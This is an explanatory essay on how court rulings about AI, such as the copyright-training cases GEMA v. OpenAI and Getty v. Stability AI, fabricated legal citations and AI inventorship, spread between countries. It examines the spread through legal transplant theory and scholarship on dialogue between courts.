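# How court rulings on AI spread across borders and shape global governance

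## Foreign rulings, precedent and AI cases: the background

Courts in many countries now hear disputes about artificial intelligence. Judges have had to decide whether a company may train an AI model on copyrighted books, whether a patent can name a machine as its inventor, and who pays when a chatbot gives false information. The questions are similar across countries, and sometimes the defendant is the same. The February 2026 world map *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a defendant in Canada, Germany and India.

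A judge who faces one of these questions may look at how a foreign court answered it, then cite, adapt or reject that answer. Comparative lawyers call a rule taken from one legal system into another a legal transplant, and they have argued for decades about how well transplants work. AI cases give them new examples to study. The cases also matter in practice because governments have agreed on few binding international rules for AI, and rulings that spread from court to court might supply some of the missing rules.

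### Precedent at home, persuasion from abroad

In common-law countries, meaning England and most of its former colonies, judges treat earlier decisions as a source of law. A binding precedent is a ruling that lower courts in the same hierarchy must follow. When the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit interprets the federal copyright statute, trial judges in California must apply its interpretation, but those in New York, who sit under a different appeals court, need not. Only the reasoning on which the result depended is binding. A later judge can also decline to apply a precedent because its facts or law differ from the case at hand, which is called distinguishing it.

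Persuasive authority is a ruling that a court may consider but need not follow. Foreign rulings ordinarily fall into this category, as do many domestic ones. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on whether training a language model on books was fair use, an open-ended US copyright defence that judges decide by weighing four statutory factors. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled on the same question in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Alsup's ruling did not bind him, and he disagreed with part of it, objecting that Alsup had brushed aside the harm AI could do to the market for the books.

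A foreign ruling starts with less persuasive force because the foreign judge was applying a different statute. Its influence depends on the rank of the court, the care of its reasoning and the similarity of the two laws. India and Canada both inherited fair dealing, a copyright defence limited to purposes listed in the statute, from British law, so a Canadian judgment on fair dealing is clearly useful to a court in Delhi. The same court would have to do more to adapt an American judgment on fair use.

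In civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe and Latin America, judges start from a legal code. Formally, a judgment settles only the dispute between its parties, and article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules. In practice, lower courts follow the highest court's settled line of rulings because it would otherwise reverse them. Some rulings are also binding by law, such as those of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which bind every German court. The civil-law and common-law traditions therefore differ less than formal doctrine suggests. Foreign influence is still easier for researchers to trace in common-law countries, where judges write long opinions discussing earlier cases and any foreign ruling they used tends to show. France's highest civil court traditionally gives very brief reasons, so its judgments may show no sign of a foreign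 ruling that its members studied beforehand.

### Trial, interim and appellate rulings

A trial court hears the evidence, finds the facts and applies the law to them. An appellate court reviews the decision, mostly for errors of law, and in common-law systems its reading of the law binds the courts below it. An interim ruling comes before the final judgment and is based on less evidence and argument. For instance, after a short hearing at which neither side has presented its full case, a judge may order a company to stop copying until the trial.

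Relying on an interim ruling from another country is risky because it may be overturned. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, the law firm's list of European cases, includes *BoligPortal v. ReData*, a dispute about the text and data mining exception. This exception, found in EU law among others, is a statutory permission to copy works for automated analysis. Under the EU's general version, owners can opt out. In October 2025, a court issued a preliminary ruling against ReData on the opt-outs, but an appeal court overturned it on 12 May 2026.

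Much of the law on AI is still new. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) surveyed suits against AI developers and users, but also included older cases about automated decision-making because most AI litigation had not yet reached final judgment. In copyright, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *map of ai copyright lawsuits* counted 107 suits worldwide on 15 February 2026, but only seven decisions on AI training. Earlier that month, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that three of the seven came from US trial judges, two from Germany, and one each from England and China. The English ruling and one of the US rulings were under appeal. Judges looking abroad for guidance on AI training that winter therefore had few rulings to consult, and none from a supreme court.

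### Why rulings in different countries come out alike

Convergence means that the rules of different countries become more similar, whatever the cause. Courts may reach similar rulings because one influenced another, because they reasoned alike without any contact, or because they followed the same higher court.

Diffusion means that a rule spreads because later courts or legislatures took account of earlier ones. *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005), an article by the political scientists Zachary Elkins and Beth Simmons, proposes using the word only for processes, not outcomes. For Elkins and Simmons, diffusion is marked by "uncoordinated interdependence", meaning that each government decides for itself but considers what others have done. They distinguish learning, in which an earlier decision supplies information, from adaptation, in which it changes the conditions under which others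 decide. Adaptation occurs, for example, when one country permits AI training and its neighbours begin to worry that developers will move there. Learning fits judges better because a court can openly adopt a foreign colleague's argument. A judge who ruled for a defendant in order to attract investment would have trouble justifying that in the judgment.

In parallel reasoning, courts reach the same answer independently, for instance because their statutes or treaties share a text. EU member states wrote their text and data mining exceptions to implement the same 2019 directive, so judges in Munich and Copenhagen start from nearly identical wording and are likely to agree at least some of the time.

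Courts that answer to the same higher court can appear to be doing either of these. A national court in the EU that is unsure what EU law means can send a question, called a preliminary reference, to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer is binding. In February 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed *Like Company v. Google*, a reference from Hungary, among the cases before that court. If Hungarian and German judges later rule alike because both are following the Court of Justice's answer, neither has borrowed from the other.

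Similar rulings are stronger evidence when courts reach them independently. Francis Galton raised this problem in 1888, after the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared customs across many societies. Galton pointed out that some of the societies might have taken a custom from a common source, in which case Tylor was counting copies. Likewise, if ten courts rule that an inventor must be human, but nine of them followed the first without much thought, the rulings amount to one opinion rather than ten. Economists call such a run of decisions an information cascade.

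Finding out which of these happened requires reading the documents. An express citation is the best single piece of evidence, since it proves that the judge knew of the foreign ruling and thought it worth mentioning. It does not prove that the ruling changed the result, because judges also cite foreign cases to reject them or to support a conclusion they had already reached. The absence of a citation proves little, especially in countries where judgments are short.

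Borrowed wording can reveal influence that a judge did not acknowledge. If two rulings share a distinctive phrase, or a test with the same steps in the same order, that suggests borrowing, as long as the researcher has checked that the courts did not both take it from the same treaty. A copied mistake is stronger evidence, because two judges are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

The order of court decisions is mostly useful for ruling out influence. The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, so the Munich judgment cannot have influenced the London one. The short interval also makes influence in the other direction less likely, though the two San Francisco rulings show that two days can be enough when the judges share a court.

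Finally, the parties' briefs show what material the judge was given. If both sides argued at length about a foreign ruling and the judgment follows its reasoning without naming it, it is reasonable to guess that the ruling influenced the judge. Briefs can also show that one litigant made the same argument in several countries, which offers another explanation for similar judgments. Stephen Thaler, an American who has sought patents for inventions he attributes to his AI system, has done this in many courts, and some of the similarity between the resulting judgments may come from the similarity of his requests. In many countries, however, briefs are not public.

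### Training, memorisation and invented cases

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer collects an enormous amount of writing, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct tokens more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any passage sensibly, and further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. The developer has to copy the writing to train on it, and most of the copyright suits challenge that copying.

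Memorisation occurs when a model retains training material in a form that can be reproduced. It happens most readily with text that appears many times in the training data, such as the lyrics of a well-known song. The model's parameters make those words, in that order, overwhelmingly probable once a user supplies the opening or the title, although the model contains no file of the lyrics. Whether this amounts to a copy is a legal question. According to the summaries in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the Munich court held in *GEMA* that it does, reasoning that the model must contain the lyrics because prompts reproduced them. The London judge in *Getty*, which concerned an image generator, held that a model is not an "infringing copy" without proof that it stored copies of the works, and saw no evidence of a memorised copy. The two courts had different evidence and applied different statutes.

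In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot fetches documents from the web or a database and bases its answer on them. The copying happens when someone asks a question, often long after training, and the answer may closely track an article published that morning. A ruling about training therefore does not automatically settle a dispute about RAG.

The way models generate text also explains fabricated citations, which are AI-generated references to nonexistent cases that are submitted to a court. Case citations follow a rigid format of two names, a volume, a series of reports, a page and a year. A model trained on many of them can produce a new one that looks flawless, and nothing in next-token prediction checks whether the case is real. Hicks (2026) describes the best-known instance, *Mata v. Avianca*, in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In that 2023 case,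 Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Retrieval reduces the problem by giving the model real documents to work from, but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which legal research tools built on RAG still produced false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests date from 2024, and the tools have changed since.

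### How much AI litigation there is

Kiesow Cortez and Maslej (2023), in *Adjudication of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Cases*, compared Europe with the United States using six hand-picked cases from 2017 to 2022, three from each side. Two years later, Assunção (2025), in *Beyond Regulation*, described AI on Trial, a dataset of 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions.

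AI on Trial includes decisions by courts and by administrative bodies such as data protection authorities. It covers only cases that involve direct or materially significant use of AI, not those that merely mention it. The project manually classified each case by jurisdiction, court or authority, year and issue, and added a short summary with excerpts from the main decisions.

Three issues account for 197 of the 500 cases. The largest group, with 92 cases, concerns the legal profession, including both lawyers who use AI and judges who refer to it. The annual count rose from three in 2021 to 32 in 2024, with another 28 recorded in early 2025. In one case, a Brazilian lawyer filed a petition with 43 invented precedents. In another, *Ross v. United States*, judges of the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals cited ChatGPT on both sides of a disagreement about what counts as common knowledge.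 Another 56 cases concern intellectual property, and their annual count rose from fewer than five before 2022 to 27 in 2024. The remaining 49 concern the use of AI by public administrations and go back to 2014. In a typical one, *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged a visa refusal in which officials had used a processing tool called Chinook, and lost because a human officer had made the final decision.

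Assunção does not explain how the project found its cases and reports no check of one coder's judgment against another's. Some of the growth may therefore reflect more intensive searching. The categories she describes also do not include whether a decision cites a foreign one, which makes it harder to study how rulings spread across borders. The dataset shows that courts in many places face similar problems, which is the condition for diffusion, but it does not show whether any diffusion took place.

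Newer counts each use their own criteria. For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched an official repository of US federal opinions in April 2026. They found 727 with the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. That left 559 from US federal courts alone, more than AI on Trial had found in 39 jurisdictions. A language model sorted most of them by topic, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. AI in legal proceedings was again the largest category, with 217 opinions, followed by intellectual property with 135 and consumer protection with 86.

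Yu and Hutson also found that judges decided these disputes mainly under doctrines older than the technology, which limits what foreign courts can borrow. Many of the privacy cases, for example, rest on an Illinois statute about biometric data and are of little use to a judge in a country without such a statute. The researchers also compared the court opinions in their study with a public database of AI incidents and found a poor match. Some harms reach court far more readily than others, so case counts are a bad guide to where AI does damage.

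Other trackers, such as the GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *DAIL* at George Washington University, include cases from the complaint onward, whether or not a court ever publishes a decision. Another, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, counted 57 American copyright suits against AI companies in late October 2025 and 85 on 25 February 2026, when it also counted 27 in the rest of the world. Its *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) put the American figure at 138 by 29 August. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that plaintiffs filed eight more AI copyright suits that month.

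The largest tally covers AI's false statements in court papers. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin of HEC Paris had logged 2,334 cases. His quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, which he attributes mostly to better models and tools. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is strongest for the United States because court information is easier to get there. The other international counts probably have the same bias, and it may well affect judges too, since they can only borrow from rulings they can find.

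## What happens to a legal rule when another country borrows it

A judge who finds a useful foreign ruling cannot assume that its rule will work at home as it did abroad. Most comparative law scholarship on this problem concerns codes and statutes. Scholars had long studied how Europe adopted Roman law, but as Graziadei recounts, legal borrowing in general became a major topic only in the last three decades of the twentieth century. The main positions date from that period, and they lead to different predictions about which AI rulings will spread.

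### Whether borrowed rules need to fit

In *Legal Transplants*, first published in 1974, the legal historian Alan Watson (1993) challenged the belief that a society's laws grow out of its own needs and character. He thought most legal change came from borrowing. One of his examples is the rules on married couples' property that began with the Visigoths, became the general law of the Iberian peninsula, and passed from Spain to California and then to other western states. The example fit his argument because these societies had little in common. In *Comparative Law and Legal Change* (1978), he remarked on "the apparent ease" with which rules can be transplanted and on their "capacity for long life."

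Watson attributed this borrowing to the legal profession. Lawyers and judges have to justify what they do by citing authority, and a rule that already exists somewhere carries more authority than a newly invented one. They therefore borrow rules even from societies very different from their own. Watson's history shows convincingly that wording and concepts moved, but it is weaker on whether the rules did the same job afterwards, a question he thought comparative lawyers did not need to ask.

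Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer at Oxford, was more cautious. *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (Kahn-Freund, 1974) addressed reformers who copy foreign legislation. He argued that legal rules lie at different points between a kidney, which a new body may reject, and a carburettor, which a mechanic can move between cars without that risk.

In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu thought that one nation's laws could suit another only by great coincidence, because laws depended on climate, religion, customs and government. Kahn-Freund replied that industry, cities and mass media had made developed countries much more alike, but that their political differences had grown. He therefore proposed a political test of how closely a rule depends on the distribution of power in its home country, including both the formal constitution and the influence of organised groups such as unions, employers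 and churches.

Kahn-Freund's most surprising example was divorce law, because family law looks like the hardest kind to move. England had just taken even details of its divorce reform from Australia and New Zealand. Ireland still banned divorce, which he attributed to the political power of the Catholic hierarchy. Court procedure moved badly, and he called it "tough law." Nineteenth-century liberals brought the English jury to France and Germany, where lawyers hated it because it upset the usual division of power between bench and bar. Both countries later replaced it with mixed panels of judges and lay people.

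Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 borrowed from American law the idea that an agreement between a union and an employer is normally a contract. American agreements were formal documents, usually covering one plant, whereas British ones were stages in continuous bargaining that relied heavily on unwritten custom. Kahn-Freund expected the contract provisions to fail and the Act's protection against unfair dismissal, which concerned individual workers, to adapt more easily. Parliament repealed the Act in 1974 but kept the unfair dismissal rules. This outcome fits his theory, although the repeal also followed a change of government.

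The test is only useful if someone says in advance where a rule lies on the scale, because "power" can explain almost any result afterwards. Under the test, trade law should move easily, and Britain did accept international rules on bills of lading. But it refused similar rules on bills of exchange. Kahn-Freund attributed this to the power and ideology of the legal profession, which was attached to its own 1882 code.

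### Whether the meaning survives

In *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997), the French comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand argued that Watson had misunderstood what a rule is. For Legrand, a rule consists of words together with the meaning that a community of lawyers gives them. That meaning depends on the lawyers' education, history and expectations, which do not move with the words to another country. The borrowing country gives the words its own meaning and so ends up with a different rule.

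Legrand quotes an exchange that shows how much he and Watson disagreed. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission had reported that English and Scottish teams trying to unify contract law approached it with opposed habits of thought. Watson found this too academic, arguing that practising lawyers and business people noticed only differences in the rules. Legrand considered the habits of thought part of the rules.

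His own main example is *O'Reilly v Mackman* (1982), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people bringing public-law claims must use a special procedure instead of an ordinary lawsuit. The ruling relied on a distinction between public and private law that English lawyers associated with France. French judges with administrative expertise had developed the distinction alongside a separate state administration. England had no such judges or administration, and the ruling led to long uncertainty about which cases had to use the special procedure.

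But much of Legrand's conclusion follows from his definition. If a rule includes its meaning, and meaning is always local, then no evidence could show that a rule had moved. He also concedes, in discussing how Roman rules on sale reached France and Prussia, that he is making his argument before there is empirical proof for it.

One of Kahn-Freund's examples suggests that a borrowed phrase sometimes keeps its meaning. Britain's race relations legislation took the phrase "national origins" from the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1972 the House of Lords held that the phrase did not cover nationality, and Kahn-Freund cited the decision as a reminder that the words might mean something else in a country with a long tradition of immigration. But in November 1973 the US Supreme Court agreed with the Lords on this point, holding in *Espinoza v. Farah* that "national origin" did not cover citizenship.

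In *Legal Irritants* (1998), the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner accepted that borrowed rules change but argued that the law around them changes too. He preferred "irritant" to "transplant" because a foreign rule disturbs the receiving system and sets off changes that nobody planned. His example was good faith, which entered British law through a 1993 EU directive on consumer contracts. Under the directive, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. A year before the directive, in *Walford v Miles*, the House of Lords had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "unworkable in practice."

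German judges and professors had built an elaborate system on good faith. They used it to add duties of disclosure and co-operation to contracts, to stop parties from abusing their rights, and to rewrite contracts when circumstances changed. Teubner thought this suited an economy in which companies formed long-term relationships and trade associations wrote standard terms. British companies competed more and co-operated less, and British judges distrusted terms that a whole trade had adopted. In a case about defective seed, the House of Lords counted it against the seller that every seed merchant used a similar clause limiting liability.

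Teubner therefore predicted that English judges would develop good faith case by case, from the facts of each relationship. He also expected them to use it more to forbid abuses by powerful companies than to require co-operation. Campbell (2014), in *Good faith and the ubiquity of the "relational" contract*, describes English law as having many specific duties of good faith but no general principle, which is close to the first prediction. Van Dunné (2015), in *On a Clear Day, You Can See the Continent*, sees English judges moving towards a general rule, though the Court of Appeal overturned one of his two leading cases. Neither account proves that the directive caused the change, and the directive did not apply to the leading cases, which were disputes between organisations.

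Teubner also revised Kahn-Freund's scale. In his version, some rules touch the rest of society only when a dispute reaches court, and these transfer fairly easily. Others are closely tied to politics, business, technology or science, and when a country borrows one of these, the related activity may not change to match.

### The transplant effect

*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) tried to measure whether it matters how a country borrows its law. It classified ten of 49 non-socialist countries as origins, meaning that they had developed their legal systems largely on their own. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

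The researchers divided the 39 countries by legal history. They called a country receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its population already knew the law's basic principles. Japan is their main example of adaptation. Its reformers tried French models, chose a largely German civil code and left room for local custom. Settler colonies counted as familiar with English law because the settlers had brought it. They classed Colombia as unreceptive because it had copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly. In all, 28 countries were unreceptive and 11 were receptive.

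The outcome was an index of "legality", which measured how well legal institutions worked between 1980 and 1995. It combined survey scores for the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or repudiate contracts. Unreceptive countries scored about 70% of a standard deviation lower than others, after allowing for legal family (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Receptive countries scored about as well as the origin countries. French law was associated with a smaller drop of 48%. Unreceptive countries were also poorer, and their weaker legal institutions accounted for all of this difference in the statistical model.

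The result for unreceptive countries held when Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified several doubtful countries and when they used different legality scores from 1997–98. But they could not separate the effect of how countries borrowed their law from the effects of other differences between them. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21. Australia and Colombia, for example, differed in much more than how they acquired their commercial law. The researchers had no data on how well any country's legal order had worked before the borrowing, and they had to judge for themselves which countries had made an informed choice. They also studied whole legal systems, so their result cannot show that a single borrowed doctrine will fail if nobody adapts it.

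### When the borrowed rule comes from a judgment

A legislature that copies a foreign statute gets the text, and its own courts must work out what it means. A judge who reads a foreign judgment also learns what happened between the parties, what they argued and why the court decided as it did. These details provide some of the meaning Legrand thought was bound to be lost, but not all of it, because judges leave out what every lawyer in their own country knows.

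Judges can also borrow smaller pieces of foreign law. A court could accept the Munich judges' reasoning in *GEMA* that a model contains lyrics it can reproduce, and still find a defence under its own statute. Common-law judges routinely compare facts and distinguish cases, so they do much of the adapting that Berkowitz and colleagues thought important. Their account of Japan somewhat supports this piecemeal method, since Japanese courts gradually introduced elements of Western law through case law before the country adopted its codes.

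A mistake is also easier to undo when a court does the borrowing than when a legislature does. Parliament had to pass another statute to repeal the Industrial Relations Act, whereas a judge can decline to follow a colleague who relied on a foreign case. But if a country's highest court adopts the foreign reasoning, that reasoning binds the lower courts. Later judges may then cite only the domestic case, which makes the foreign origin harder to see.

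Pressure also plays a smaller part. Morin and Gold (2014), in *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, argue that coercion tends to start the spread of intellectual property rules to developing countries, and that other mechanisms, such as socialisation, later take over. A foreign government can threaten a legislature with trade sanctions, but it would have trouble making a judge cite a case. Judges have their own motives for citing foreign cases and remain free not to.

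Courts sometimes refuse to follow a foreign ruling even when it comes from a closely related legal system. In *Invercargill City Council v Hamlin*, a New Zealand homeowner sued the council whose inspector had approved defective foundations. The House of Lords had ruled out such claims in England, but New Zealand's courts allowed them. In 1996 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, let the New Zealand rule stand. Teubner cites the case as recognition that one general principle, here negligence, can properly lead to different rules in different societies.

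### What each theory predicts about AI rulings

Watson's theory implies that courts will borrow when their own law gives them little authority on AI and a foreign ruling gives them more. Borrowing should depend on which languages a country's lawyers read and where they trained, and only a little on whether the country has AI developers or large publishers. Spamann presents evidence that legal materials still spread within legal families, though he notes this need not change the substance of the law. Watson would be wrong about AI if courts with similar statutes and access to the same foreign rulings divided according to the interests of local industry.

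Kahn-Freund's test gives different answers for different doctrines:

- The rule that an inventor must be human should travel well, because few organised groups depend on the answer and a company can usually name a person.
- Rulings on AI training should travel badly, because publishers, music companies and developers have different amounts of power in different countries. Fair use should be especially hard to move, because it lets judges make policy that many countries leave to legislatures.
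- Courts should readily agree that lawyers must check their citations, but penalties should stay local, since they depend on who disciplines the profession. Orders to disclose training data should also stay local.
- Liability for accidents should travel fairly well, because Kahn-Freund thought that accidents raised much the same problems everywhere.

If a court outside the United States adopted the whole fair use analysis without legislation, that would be strong evidence against his view. So would the spread of one country's penalties or disclosure orders to courts with a different division of power.

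Legrand's claim can be tested only in a weaker form: a court that borrows a word such as "copy", "transformative" or "author" will weigh different things from the court it borrowed from, and will reach different results on similar facts. The differences should be greatest when the borrowing is between common-law and civil-law countries. A line of cases would count against him if courts took a foreign test, applied it for the same reasons and reached similar results. *Getty* and *GEMA* do not test his claim, because the two courts disagreed without either having borrowed from the other.

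Teubner's theory can be tested by looking at what happens after a country borrows a ruling. If the theory is right, a rule that developers need permission to train on music should lead to collective licences where organisations already license music for many owners, and to private deals or more lawsuits where they do not. Related legal doctrines should change too. The inventor rule should cause much less disruption because less business depends on it. If a borrowed training rule produced the same licences and the same later case law everywhere, Teubner would be wrong. These effects may take years to appear, so their absence from the first few rulings would be weak evidence against the theory.

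The transplant-effect study suggests that a borrowed ruling will last longer if the court explains how it fits local law, or if the two legal systems are already similar. An Indian court's use of Canadian fair dealing cases should therefore last longer than its use of American fair use cases. This prediction would be wrong if later courts follow unexplained borrowings just as faithfully.

Some AI disputes are better than others for testing the theories of Watson, Kahn-Freund and Teubner against each other. All three would expect the inventor rule to spread, so its spread would not help to choose between them. A judge's refusal to adopt fair use is also ambiguous, because a statute with a closed list of purposes may leave her no choice. Individual parts of the American analysis are more useful tests. For example, a judge applying fair dealing may be free to consider whether AI output harms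 the market for the original works, and can then follow the American reasoning or use her own.

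## How a foreign ruling reaches a judge, and why the judge uses it

A judge can follow a foreign court's reasoning on AI training only if someone brings it to her attention. Theories of legal transplants mostly leave out this step, although it determines which rulings she can choose from.

### Who brings the ruling

A foreign ruling usually reaches a judge through a lawyer in the case. A company such as OpenAI faces suits in several countries, so when it wins in one, its lawyers in the others can cite the ruling. Its opponents have the same reason to share the rulings it loses. Each side presents the rulings that help it. American lawyers, for instance, ordinarily don't have to tell a court about an unhelpful foreign ruling, because their duty to disclose such authority covers only the controlling jurisdiction. A small publisher with one local lawyer may never find a foreign ruling that would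 have helped it.

Some claimants plan a series of cases. Stephen Thaler did this with his patent applications, and GEMA, the society that licenses music for German composers and publishers, is doing it with AI developers. After suing OpenAI over lyrics, it sued the music generator Suno over the music itself. According to a March 2026 post on the blog Conflict of Laws, GEMA's claim explicitly included, for the first time, training that both parties said took place entirely in the United States. A repeat claimant can use its first judgment in the second case and try a wider claim.

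Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* reports that on 31 July 2026 the Munich court in the Suno case also ruled on claims under American copyright law. To decide such claims, a court has to find out what American law is, and it reads American rulings as evidence. A judge who borrows from a foreign ruling, however, is applying her own country's law and can ignore that ruling.

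Outsiders to a case can also cite foreign law to the judge if the court lets them intervene or file a brief. The European Union filed a brief in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court considered the death penalty for crimes committed by juveniles. In AI copyright cases, associations of publishers, record companies and developers are the most likely to do this, because their members follow litigation in many countries.

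Judges and their law clerks also do their own research. The Constitutional Court of South Africa and the Supreme Court of Israel take on foreign clerks, who already know the law of their home countries. Clerks are one of the few sources of evidence about unacknowledged borrowing. In *A Typology of Transjudicial Communication*, Slaughter (1994) drew on confidential interviews with clerks of foreign courts and concluded that judges use foreign opinions without naming them.

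A clerk researching AI training would probably start with a case tracker or a law firm's note, and these are selective. Taylor Wessing generally leaves out cases from outside Europe and warns that its list can never be complete, since courts do not publish every case. The map by ChatGPT Is Eating the World reduces the reasoning in *GEMA v. OpenAI* to a few short phrases, though another court would also need to know about the evidence and the statute. Law firms also frame the rulings. Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* presents *GEMA* and *Getty* as a disagreement and predicts that an international consensus will take years. No judgment is known to have relied on a tracker, but such reliance would rarely be recorded.

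Judges also meet one another. Europe's constitutional courts hold a conference every three years, and European judges and clerks told Slaughter informally that ideas were increasingly passing between their courts. This is weak evidence, because people who attend such meetings have some reason to think them useful.

### What the judge does with it

A judge who has a foreign ruling before her can follow it, adapt it, distinguish it, reject it or cite it without relying on it. Two judges in the same case may react differently. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer that allegedly contained a decomposed snail. The House of Lords had to decide whether the manufacturer owed a duty of care to someone who had not bought the bottle from it. New York's highest court had already held a car maker liable to someone who had not bought the car from it, in *MacPherson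 v. Buick* (1916).

Lord Atkin, in the majority, was pleased that the American judge had stated the law as he himself wished to state it. Lord Buckmaster dissented. He said American cases had no authority because, even if the two countries' law had the same source, "its current may well flow in different channels." He also distinguished *MacPherson* because the New York judge seemed to have treated a car as a dangerous article. Gelter and Siems (2013), in *Citations to Foreign Courts*, quote Atkin to support the idea that legal systems share a common core and Buckmaster to support the idea that law is national.

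Adapting a ruling means taking part of its reasoning and changing it to fit. A court that borrowed the memorisation reasoning in *GEMA* might also require proof that ordinary users can get the song out of the model. Such changes can in turn influence the court that the reasoning came from. Slaughter imagines a British court that takes the German principle of proportionality from the European Court of Human Rights and interprets it in light of British ideas about due process. The European court would then have to take account of the British version in its next survey of national practice.

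Decorative citations are harder to recognise. Gelter and Siems divide foreign citations into those that concern the result of the foreign case, those that concern its reasoning, and those that are ornamental. They found that some courts' citations were often superficial. One rough test is whether the judgment still gives a complete reason for its result without the citation. If it does, the foreign ruling may have contributed nothing, or the judge may have absorbed its argument so fully that she no longer needed to cite it.

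### Why judges look abroad

Slaughter classified contacts between courts by form and by how much the courts respond to each other. Horizontal contact is between courts of the same rank in different countries, and vertical contact is between a national court and a supranational one, such as the Court of Justice of the European Union. The two can combine, as when a supranational court takes a principle from one member state and passes it on to the others.

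In what she calls a monologue, the court that wrote the ruling may not know that anyone abroad is reading it. In a dialogue, each court answers the other. In 1974, for example, Germany's Constitutional Court refused to give European Community law priority over German fundamental rights, because the Community did not protect those rights well enough. The Court of Justice developed its own protections, and in 1986 the German court stopped checking Community law against German rights. Most borrowing in AI cases is probably monologue, though a preliminary reference such as *Like Company v. Google* is closer to dialogue.

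Her most useful observation is that a judge who only wants an idea has no reason to credit its source, and professional pride discourages doing so. The UN Human Rights Committee, for instance, sometimes used reasoning "virtually identical" to that of the European Court of Human Rights without mentioning it. A judge who cites a source openly therefore probably has a further purpose, such as persuading the parties and the public that the decision is sound. If so, citation counts partly reflect how much judges want other courts' support for their decisions.

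Slaughter also lists ways that contact between courts can make them more willing to accept international obligations. One is that a national court is more comfortable restricting its own government if courts elsewhere are doing the same. She described her article as exploratory and drew many of its examples from human rights and European law, where treaties or a common mission bring judges together. Judges hearing a commercial dispute between a newspaper and an AI developer have less to connect them, although copyright has its own treaties.

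The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron was more interested in what would justify the practice. In *Roper*, Justice Anthony Kennedy had called foreign law instructive but had not explained why an American court should consult it. Waldron's *Foreign Law and the Modern Ius Gentium* (2005) offered an explanation based on a Roman idea. *Ius gentium*, or the law of nations, originally meant rules that the Romans believed they shared with neighbouring peoples and applied to foreigners who could not rely on Roman law. Waldron uses the phrase for the common answers that legal systems have reached to shared problems, including those of contract, property and crime.

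He compares this body of law to science. If a new epidemic reached the United States, health officials would look beyond American research for treatments that other countries had tried and checked, then ask whether local conditions called for changes. Judges with a hard problem should likewise consider how others have solved it.

Waldron's comparison with science limits what a judge may cite. Scientists trust a finding because others have tested it and built on it, and Waldron thinks foreign law draws its authority from the same kind of consensus. He rejects taking a little inspiration from Britain and a little more from France. By this standard, a judge deciding an AI training case in early 2026 had almost nothing to cite, because the few existing decisions did not agree. Citing *GEMA* alone would have meant relying on one court's decision without the consensus Waldron requires.

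Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice in the early twentieth century, would have objected that law needs a definite authority behind it and that a law of all nations has none. Waldron replies that a judge can learn from shared foreign answers without treating them as binding. He has more trouble saying when a consensus exists, and admits that there is no precise test and that a judge could pick whichever consensus suits her. Judges also can't check whether they were right about fairness in the way doctors can see whether patients recover.

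The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argues that judges cooperate mainly to protect their own institutions. In 1993 he compared national courts to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all have been willing to enforce international law against their governments, but none wanted to go first, because a court acting alone would constrain its own government and not the others. In *Reclaiming Democracy*, Benvenisti (2008) thought that courts had begun to overcome this problem in cases about terrorism, migration and the environment.

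His explanation starts with international bargaining. Powerful countries and companies press a government to accept their terms. If its court is likely to strike those terms down, the government can truthfully say it cannot agree, which strengthens its position. But this works only if the other side cannot get the same terms from another country. If a court blocks imports of hazardous waste, for instance, the waste may go to a neighbouring country whose judges are more permissive. Courts in similar countries therefore need to rule the same way, and citing one another's rulings helps them do so.

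Courts can cooperate without anyone organising it. In a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely, players who value the future enough can sustain cooperation by cooperating for as long as the others do. Judges who hear migration cases have gone further and set up an international body to promote uniform rulings. Benvenisti (2009) later added, in *National Courts, Domestic Democracy, and the Evolution*, that joint action makes any one court or country less likely to be singled out and punished.

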